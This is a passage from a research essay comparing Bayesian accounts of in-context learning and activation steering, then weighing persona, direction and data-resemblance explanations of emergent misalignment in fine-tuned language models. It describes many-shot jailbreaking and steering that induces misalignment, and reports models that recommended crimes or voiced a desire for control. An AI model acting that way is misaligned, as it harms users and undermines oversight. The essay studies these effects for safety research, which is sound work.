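An explanation from training data and an account of the network's algorithm can both be true yet be largely unrelated. They would be more closely connected if one theory predicted the effects of changing both the prompt and the activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose such a theory in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their theory, which builds on an older account of in-context learning, examples in the prompt are evidence about which character the model should portray, and steering changes how probable that character is before any evidence.

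### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as true. Nobody trained it on this exercise, and its parameters don't change as it processes the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to the structure of ordinary documents. The sentences of a biography are related, so a network that predicts text well must infer the kind of document from its early sentences. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that the sentences share a concept. In the Curie prompt, the concept is that a nationality follows each name.

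Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probability of a concept in the light of a prompt. The prior is the concept's probability before the prompt, and the likelihood is how probable the prompt would be if the concept were the right one. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all concepts add up to 1, gives the concept's probability after the prompt. The prediction is then an average over concepts:

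p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, one concept comes to dominate the sum. If another concept makes each example half as probable as the right concept does, ten examples divide its odds relative to the right concept by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Xie and colleagues prove that this process finds the right answer under certain assumptions. The language model must match the distribution of its pretraining text exactly, that text must come from a fairly simple random process, and the prompt's concept must be among those in pretraining. Each example must also provide enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because a real biography would go on from Einstein's nationality to his occupation, not to Gandhi. The researchers also trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older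 type of network without attention heads, on artificial text with shared concepts, and both types learned from examples in their prompts. The account is therefore behavioural and doesn't depend on induction heads or any other particular mechanism.

A general result about training supports the same conclusion. If hidden concepts generate the text, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian one. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) stress in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that this result holds for any network design but doesn't show whether a given network can reach the optimum.

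*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models make predictions as a Bayesian would. It gives the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next result directly, or first make up results for some of the missing patients. The made-up results contain no new information, so a Bayesian's prediction should be the same on average either way. In tests with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings, especially when they generated long runs of data. The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian. These models are old, but the result means that a Bayesian theory of in-context learning has to specify which parts of Bayesian inference it relies on.

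### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues rely mainly on how evidence adds to a prior. They consider a concept, c, such as a psychopathic persona, and an alternative, c′, which covers any behaviour that doesn't fit c. The model must say whether it would make a statement like "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Before this question, the prompt may contain up to 128 others, each with the answer the persona would give.

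The odds of the persona are the probability of c divided by the probability of c′. If x is the prompt, taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The second term is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that doesn't fit it. All N answers fit the persona, so c loses nothing while c′ loses the same amount N times, and the evidence should grow in proportion to N. In practice, language models learn less from each further example. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, the total is approximately

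A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α)

where γ = A/(1 − α). With α = 0, every example counts equally. The closer α is to 1, the less the later examples count. This discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The researchers included it because earlier studies had found such a pattern in models' learning curves.

The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular directions, one for each concept. Bigelow and colleagues infer that a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds of a concept. Let h be the activations, d the persona's direction and w the weights. Steering with strength m replaces h with h + md, and the weighted sum becomes

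w·(h + md) = w·h + m(w·d)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Since w·d is a fixed number, which we can call a, steering adds a·m to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. A change in the prior would do the same. If b is the log prior odds without steering, the complete model is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds))

Applying an S-shaped function to the log odds gives the probability of the persona, and the researchers assume that the model gives the persona's answer with the same probability. One equation in their paper has a minus sign before the log odds, but the appendix defines the function with the opposite sign, so the result is the same.

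### What the formula predicts

Take a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then 2m − 6 + √N, which gives these probabilities of answering as the persona would:

| Examples in the prompt | Steering against the persona (m = −1) | No steering (m = 0) | Steering towards it (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

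The model switches to the persona when the log odds reach zero. Without steering this takes 36 examples, because √36 = 6. It takes 16 examples with m = 1 and 64 with m = −1. In general, the switching point is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

One unit of steering towards the persona saves 20 examples, but one unit against it costs 28, since later examples count for less.

Steering with m = 1 always adds 2 to the log odds, but how much this changes the answers depends on how close the model is to switching. With an empty prompt, it raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, which a developer could easily overlook. With 16 examples, it raises the probability from 12% to 50%. The formula also helps explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples overcomes a model's safety training. The first examples seem to do almost nothing, and then the answers change quickly.

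The most informative prediction is that the effects of prompting and steering add in the log odds. Steering could instead have increased the effect of each example, multiplying the evidence term rather than adding to the prior. It would then have no effect with an empty prompt, and its effect on the log odds would grow as the prompt got longer.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of 1,000 statements each. The sets represented psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model that just said "yes" more often would not seem to have adopted the persona. They found each persona's direction by comparing answers that matched the persona with answers that didn't, and steered the model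 at layer 12.

They averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, then fitted a, b, γ and α to these 725 averages. To test the formula, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted those results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, and for the switching point it was 0.97. Results were similar for Gemma 2 9B (0.97 for both) and Qwen 2.5 7B (0.98 and 0.91). In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for probabilities was 0.98, although the model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

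The formula also worked outside the original personas. When the model learned from a prompt to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news, the correlation was 0.96. It was 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

These fits are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The researchers tested the formula only on held-out steering strengths, most of which lay between strengths they had used for fitting, and they refitted the parameters for every model and dataset, so the formula can't predict how many examples a new persona will need until somebody has collected data on that persona. A high correlation is also fairly easy to achieve when the probabilities range from almost 0 to almost 1, because many S-shaped formulas would follow the same broad trend.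 Fitting a rival formula in which steering multiplies the evidence, instead of adding to it, would show how strongly the data support addition.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula fits averages better than it fits individual prompts. They compare this to findings in psychology that the average judgement of many people can be close to optimal when the individual judgements are not. The predicted switching point is therefore only a rough guide to whether one particular prompt will jailbreak a model.

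The formula also holds only within a limited range of steering strengths, which for Llama 3.1 8B was from −3 to 3 on the three darker personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 on the two nihilistic ones. With much stronger steering, the formula predicts near certainty, but the model's answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. That model might represent the personas in a way that a single direction can't capture, it might not represent them at all, or the method might have produced a poor steering vector. Finally, the theory gives a concept only two values, so a model either has the persona or does not.

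### Unification without reduction

Reducing the theory to facts about the network, in Nagel's sense, would require deriving the whole formula from those facts. The steering term comes closest, since a·m follows from the assumption that a weighted sum of activations gives the log odds, but the researchers estimated a from the model's answers rather than calculating it from the parameters. They have no comparable derivation of γN^(1−α), whose form comes from learning curves, and they chose b to fit the data. The derivation also does not identify which parts of the network compute the likelihood of the examples.

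One link between the levels could be tested directly. If the persona's log odds are a weighted sum of activations, then examples should change that sum by the amount the formula predicts. In the illustration, 36 examples raise the log odds by 6, as much as steering with m = 3 would. A researcher could measure the weighted sum after different numbers of examples and check whether it rises in proportion to √N. Fitting the formula to the model's answers can't test this link, because examples might affect the answers without acting through the direction.

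A sceptic could also accept the formula but reject its interpretation. The same equation can be written, without any reference to priors, as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. Calling steering a change in the prior adds something only if steering resembles a prior in other ways, such as how much of its effect remains after new evidence.

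Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses. They took the difference in activations between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it at the last few positions of a record. This changed the model's prediction for the next toss. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24% in Qwen3 8B. The difference in predictions between real records shrank less, to 42% and 43% of its original size. A neutral passage of the same length about a library didn't remove the steered change, so the evidence from the new tosses must have reduced it. But in Qwen3.8 27B, when the researchers added the activation difference at 16 positions, the steered change survived the new tosses at least as well as the real difference did.

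Bigelow and colleagues had steered the model the whole time it was reading the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues agree that this kind of steering adds a constant to the log odds and that new evidence doesn't remove it. The formula therefore still holds, but in two of the three models steering behaved like a prior only while it continued, whereas a real change in the prior would have persisted after the steering stopped.

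The theory is best described as a unification, because it not only describes prompts and steering in the same terms but also states how much of one can replace the other. Somebody who studied only prompts or only steering could not have predicted that one unit of steering would replace 20 examples. The theory is not a reduction, because it relates prompts and steering to the model's answers without describing most of what happens in between. The same behavioural law could hold in networks that weigh evidence in quite different ways.

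### How a network might weigh the evidence

Bigelow and colleagues list several questions that they can't answer with their formula. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, which might mean that the belief is located there, but they don't know whether the network computes likelihoods in earlier or later layers. They also don't know whether the network's method resembles any standard algorithm for approximate Bayesian inference.

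Matching the Bayesian answer does not settle such questions. Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. In one task, each sequence used a new secret code that paired 20 symbols with 20 others. The network couldn't have memorised the codes, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. As the sequence revealed more pairs, the network had to spread its probability evenly over the remaining symbols, and it did so almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that calling the network Bayesian in this sense describes its inputs and outputs.

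Different circuits can also support in-context learning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced circuits and found an induction head in one phase of learning and a different kind of circuit in another. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes that deep transformers spread the inference across their layers, with each layer refining the result.

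The most complete mechanism so far comes from networks with only 4,051 parameters. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained them on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause, either plus or minus, and the other two for its effects. Each effect had the same sign as the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group. A Bayesian who sees one effect will favour a cause of the same sign, and a second effect of that sign should double the log odds. If the two effects have opposite signs, they cancel out.

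The networks did this in two steps. First, an attention head averaged the symbols it had seen, producing a coordinate that recorded only whether the evidence pointed to plus, minus or neither. The average of two matching effects is no larger than one effect alone, so a later step had to account for their number. The final normalisation did this by dividing the activations by a measure of their overall size. The activations were smaller after two effects than after one, so the division gave the evidence more weight. For combinations that the researchers had left out of training, the activations shrank less and the predicted log odds fell short of double.

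Mohammadpour and Franke then steered the networks along this coordinate. Under Bayes' rule, a network's prediction about an effect it hasn't seen should depend on its prediction about the cause. For example, if the cause is plus with probability 0.9, and effects match it 90% of the time, the unseen effect should be plus with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Steering changed both predictions together, approximately as the rule requires. This is much better evidence that a network carries out Bayesian inference than a good fit to its ordinary answers, because the researchers changed the proposed belief directly and checked more than one consequence.

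But the result also shows that Bayesian inference need not produce Bigelow and colleagues' formula. In the small networks, the same amount of steering changed the log odds of the cause more after two effects than after one, because the normalisation amplified the steering along with the evidence. In the formula, steering adds the same amount to the log odds however many examples the prompt contains. The formula's good fits to Llama are therefore some evidence that Llama doesn't combine steering and examples as the small networks do. Mohammadpour and Franke warn that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

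### What follow-up studies found in larger models

Researchers know more about how larger models represent beliefs than about how they update them. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that internal representations move along an axis ordered by uncertainty as evidence accumulates. Their correlations with the correct Bayesian values were between 0.65 and 0.80, but this does not establish causation.

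Other studies give reason to doubt that a belief lies along a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers, from which it inferred their average and spread. As the average varied, the activations followed a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700, the predictions halfway had roughly the right average but far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve largely avoided this.

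Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar pattern for days of the week. Steering along a curve through the activations moved the model's answer from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the differences between the model's answers. For people's ages, the correlation was above 0.99 for distances along the curve but only 0.36 for straight-line distances.

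These findings make it unlikely that the formula for personas with two values will also work for concepts with many values. But they don't refute it for those personas. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, which may be why the formula works for moderate steering and fails for strong steering.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) replaced the single concept with a set of related ones. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate a story after every sentence for happiness, sadness, anger and three other emotions. Emotions close together in its ratings were also close together in its activations, with a correlation of 0.92. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the distances between emotions partly predicted this spillover. The original formula cannot describe such spillover. The new study can, but it does not explain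 how the model computes likelihoods from a story or turns its beliefs into predictions.

The best clue to that process comes from how much new outcomes change a model's predictions. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a probability of 0.5 for the next toss. If all rates of heads were considered equally likely at the start, another head should raise the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues used such differences to measure the weight of a model's existing estimate in new tosses. A list of 64 outcomes and a summary of the same outcomes should both carry the weight of 64 tosses. Across nine models, the lists carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summaries 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest did. Both forms came close, at 58 to 67, only when models wrote out the counts while reasoning.

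Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the models estimate the strength of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping an internal count. To test this, they blocked later positions in Llama 3.1 8B from attending to the first 48 outcomes in a list of 64. The network had already processed the last 16 with the first 48 in view, so their activations could have carried a running total. The prediction kept only about a third of its dependence on the record, and its weight fell to 29% of what it had been. Nobody has identified the attention heads that retrieve information from the list or the steps that turn it into log odds. If the proposal is right, researchers cannot find the strength of a model's belief stored along one direction, because the network recomputes it for each question.

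## Comparing the data and direction accounts of emergent misalignment

Bigelow and colleagues could calculate how much steering has the same effect as a given number of examples in a prompt, but nobody has a comparable formula for fine-tuning. Flawed training examples might make a model broadly harmful by strengthening a direction linked to malicious characters, or they might mainly change its answers to prompts that resemble those examples. Researchers who study the internals of misaligned models have mostly looked for the direction. Li and colleagues argue for the explanation based on resemblance, and against those based on a shared direction or a persona.

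### Directions found inside misaligned models

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the "toxic persona" feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, using part of its pretraining data, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 test prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money, through the original model and nine misaligned versions of it. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most and steered the model with each one, keeping the strength low enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. From these, they identified ten features that could produce misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones.

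The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is highly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The rise in the "toxic persona" feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one, whether the training data was insecure code or bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

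It matters whether researchers select features before or after interpreting them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers pick features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention toxic content or uncensored characters and those that rank highly for several training sets. Features chosen this way are bound to look like shared personas. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by ranking and steering their features before interpreting them.

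However, the feature can be active without the model giving harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activity rose with only 5% bad data, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature is therefore useful as an early warning, but something else must determine when the model starts to misbehave.

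The feature also accounts for only some kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend crimes but did not increase its factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effect of a single feature. The insecure-code model was the most unusual, as it was more likely than the others to mention a desire for control and less likely to give users harmful advice.

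In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method on copies of one open-weight model fine-tuned on different sets of bad advice. For each copy, they averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the similarities were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Activations in such a model have 5,120 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.01 or 0.02 of zero.

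Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction from the activations. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, this means replacing h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

so that nothing remains along v. Removing a direction found in layer 24 from every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it from layer 24 alone reduced the rate to 4%. The same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. Soligo and colleagues warned that the success of a single direction does not rule out a more complex representation.

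Runjin Chen and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's persona vectors, derived directions from descriptions of traits instead of from a misaligned model. They found that movement along directions such as "evil" predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour. But negative traits tended to rise together, so the "evil" direction may not be specific to evil. When they penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. A single network can therefore represent the same trait in more than one way, which counts against identifying the trait with any one direction.

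### Inferring a character from training examples

The existence of a direction does not explain why training on bad code would strengthen it. Marks and colleagues suggest a reason in their persona selection model, in which training examples serve as evidence about the Assistant's character.

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to put a security hole in a novice's program. After one such example the odds are 1 to 100, and after three they are even. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would be equally likely to provide it, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000 however many examples the model saw. Fine-tuning changes a network far more gradually, but the calculation shows why the user's request matters so much.

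Developers can use this effect through inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying. The control in which users requested insecure code works the same way.

Nadaf tested this reasoning at the start of training, with Qwen2.5 14B. One training set contained insecure code that nobody had asked for, and the other contained the same code with an educational reason. Nadaf calculated how the first training step on each set would change the relative probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The unrequested code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers on 69% of 75 groups of prompts, as the persona selection model predicts. The difference was small, about 7% of the push common to both sets.

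The difference disappeared in the model's actual answers. After training, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The control that best supports the persona explanation in GPT-4o therefore did not replicate in this smaller model. Nadaf also notes that users can still bring out the unwanted behaviour in some inoculated models, so inoculation may not remove it completely.

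Marks and colleagues allow that fine-tuning may do more than update a model's hypotheses about a character. In one of their examples, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a dangerous one if it lands tails. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Training the Assistant had changed the model's predictions about a coin in the user's message, which updating hypotheses about the Assistant's character would not obviously do.

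Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that learns to switch between characters, perhaps to keep users engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim. Finding a persona feature does not show which of these views is right. They add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that form later, which would bias researchers towards finding evidence for personas.

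### Predicting harm from resemblance

Li and colleagues tried to predict, before any fine-tuning, which prompts a misaligned model would answer harmfully. They ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged the activations to find the centre of the training data, c. For a new prompt with activations h, they defined

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of h and c

The new prompts were 822 real requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers started with 2,000 and kept those that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

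They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average harm rating. The rank correlation, which is −1 if one order exactly reverses the other, averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Prompts that the original model represented much like the training data were therefore the most likely to receive harmful answers after fine-tuning.

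The researchers also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. In one dataset, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It states this preference in conversation in the original version, and writes a Python function that returns the same sentence in the new one. The researchers similarly converted medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice. The code formats caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice formats.

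This result fits the distance explanation, because the evaluation questions look more like requests for advice than like requests for code. It also fits the persona explanation, because a sentence inside a function is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character than the same sentence said to a user. The result would support the persona explanation more strongly if persona theorists had predicted the size of the reduction beforehand.

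Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support for the data account in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They paired each of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination, and tested them on the rest. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor would be more likely to give misaligned answers when tutoring finance than when summarising medical texts.

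The same pattern appeared in data with no moral content. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, in which each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They arbitrarily labelled one answer "misaligned" and fine-tuned the model to give it for a single combination of topic and task. The model began giving the "misaligned" answer elsewhere too, especially on similar tasks. The data contained no malicious character for the model to adopt, so narrowly trained behaviour can spread in this way without a persona. The experiment can't show that malice in a large language model spreads for the same reason.

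### Weaknesses of the distance measure

A correlation of −0.73 sounds as though distance predicts the answer to any given prompt fairly well. It doesn't, because Li and colleagues correlated averages, and averaging 20 prompts removes much of the variation between them. If r is the correlation for individual prompts, R is the correlation for averages of 20, and everything except distance varies independently from prompt to prompt, then

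R² = r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/20)

The linear correlation in the study averaged −0.72, very close to the rank correlation. With this value, the formula gives a correlation of about −0.23 for individual prompts. Distance may therefore be a good guide to which kinds of prompts are dangerous but a poor guide to whether a particular prompt is.

The researchers also reported each correlation for the layer where it was strongest, which exaggerates its size. The relationship was negative across many layers, so its sign is more reliable than its size. These correlations use cosine similarity. With straight-line distance, the correlation for the Gemma model trained on insecure code became positive, because that model's activations vary greatly in length and this variation dominates the measure.

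GPT-5.4's ratings of harmfulness agreed moderately with human ratings of 200 answers (a correlation of 0.60), and about as well with the ratings of two other models. Random errors by the judge would weaken the relationship with distance, so they can't have created it. A systematic error could have created it, for example if the judge rated free-ranging advice as more harmful than an equally bad translation.

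A more serious problem is that some prompts leave more room for harm than others. A question about an investment, for example, gives a model more opportunity to give dangerous advice than a request to translate a sentence. Askin and colleagues confirmed that prompts with more room for harm received more harmful answers. For the three advice datasets, Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. In eight of the 12 combinations, distance from the training data may therefore partly be a proxy for how much room a prompt leaves for harm. The other four used insecure code, for which Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

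Distance also failed to predict harm when the researchers changed a prompt without changing its meaning. Adding a random token to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but across such additions and paraphrases, the correlations between distance and harm ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. The researchers then fitted a direction in the original model's activations to predict the harm ratings directly, and its predictions had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 with the ratings. Their most reliable predictor is therefore a direction, although they fitted it separately for each model and training set.

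### How distance and a direction can work together

Distance and direction are both facts about a model's activations, and a simple calculation shows how they could be two parts of one mechanism. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a table of parameters W, giving hW. One training step on an example with activations t changes the parameters by

ΔW = −η tᵀg

where η is the size of the step, tᵀ is t written as a column, and g records how the loss depends on the layer's output. The step changes the output for another prompt, h, by

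hΔW = −η (h·t) g

The change lies along g for every prompt, and its size depends on h·t, which measures how much the prompt resembles the training example. If t is (1, 0), the output for a prompt with activations (0.8, 0.6) changes 80% as much as the output for the training example, while the output for (0, 1) doesn't change at all. In this simplified picture, the direction determines what the training does to the output, and how strongly it affects each prompt depends on the prompt's distance from the training example. A different training set may have a different g, so the calculation gives no reason to expect all training sets to share one direction.

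In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found such a mechanism behind a related effect. They fine-tuned models on acceptable answers, such as advice to researchers to preserve their data. The models then gave similar advice where it was unacceptable, for example about mobile app users' private data. In the original model, the activations for the training and test questions were very similar, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar ways. The researchers averaged the shift over the training questions and added it to the original model's activations on the test questions. The original model then began to give the unacceptable answers too.

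They also reduced the resemblance during fine-tuning, by subtracting the average activations for the test questions from those for the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. Li and colleagues don't have this kind of causal evidence, because they measured resemblance but didn't change it. However, the intervention also made the models learn their training answers somewhat less well, which might explain part of the improvement. The misalignment was also narrow. Training on one subject seldom caused it in another, and the directions for different subjects were almost perpendicular. The results therefore show how distance and direction can fit together, but they don't prove that this happens in emergent misalignment.

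Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers to the same user requests, and only the incorrect answers caused misalignment. Li and colleagues' main distance measure, however accurate, can't explain this difference, because it uses only the prompts and so gives the same distances in both cases. It can help explain where harmful answers appear once training has misaligned a model. The other accounts have to explain how the content of the answers causes the misalignment, perhaps through a feature or a character.

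### Whether one direction serves every dataset

On this question the two sides do disagree. Soligo and colleagues claimed that models misaligned by different data converge on nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues extracted directions by the same method from models trained on a wider range of data, and found that the convergence stops at the boundary between advice and code:

| Original model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
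|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They then tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If one direction carried misalignment in every model, removing it should have lowered the rate regardless of which model it came from. Both sides make claims about directions in activations, so placing the explanations at different levels can't reconcile them.

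The similarities leave room for a weaker claim, that the models share a component. An average difference between misaligned and aligned answers contains everything that distinguishes them, including subject and style. Imagine that the advice direction is 1 part toxic persona and 3 parts bad advice, while the code direction is 1 part toxic persona and 3 parts desire for control. If those three ingredients are perpendicular, the cosine similarity is

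(1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

The directions would look almost unrelated even though both models had become more toxic. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the "toxic persona" feature was active in both the code model and the advice models, while the code model's overall pattern of features was the most distinctive. It would not explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse. That result needs repeating, because it comes from one pair of models and Li and colleagues report no comparison with removing a random direction.

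The fine-tuning method may matter too. Soligo and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, while Li and colleagues changed all the parameters. Nadaf describes an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code activated a persona direction in a 32-billion-parameter model, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The disagreement about code could therefore be partly due to the difference in training methods. Repeating Li and colleagues' comparison with low-rank fine-tuning would settle this.

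Nadaf looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any misalignment training. The model read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations defined a four-dimensional region for each of four subjects, including code. These regions overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random regions. Adding the shared structure to the untouched model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

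When Nadaf removed this structure throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random region of the same size made almost no difference. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may have lost the ability to represent any bad character as well as the tendency to become one.

A four-dimensional region can contain perpendicular directions, so Nadaf's result and the near-zero similarities for code could both be correct. Advice and code might use different parts of one persona region. Nadaf did not test this in a misaligned code model, and the removal experiment covered only advice.

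Other evidence for convergence has the same gap, because it comes only from models trained on advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misalignment direction, and three of the top five were the same in all three versions. In the financial version, replacing the output of the top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads had no such benefit. The improvement was smaller in the medical version, from 38.9% to 22.9%. This extends the evidence for convergence from directions to the attention heads that write to them.

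Misalignment directions also don't seem to converge across model families. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma. Within most of these families, a misalignment direction had a large effect and a random direction had almost none. When directions were translated from one family to another, random directions worked about as well as misalignment directions. There is currently good evidence for a common direction among models that share both a starting point and an advice format, but little evidence beyond that.

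### What the persona test rules out

Li and colleagues' case against personas rests on a comparison with models that they had prompted to be evil. They took four models and made each one misaligned in three ways: by fine-tuning it on insecure code, by telling it to be evil, and by putting eight harmful answers in its prompt. Then they measured the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure code, this time on all 2,000 of the original requests:

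| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
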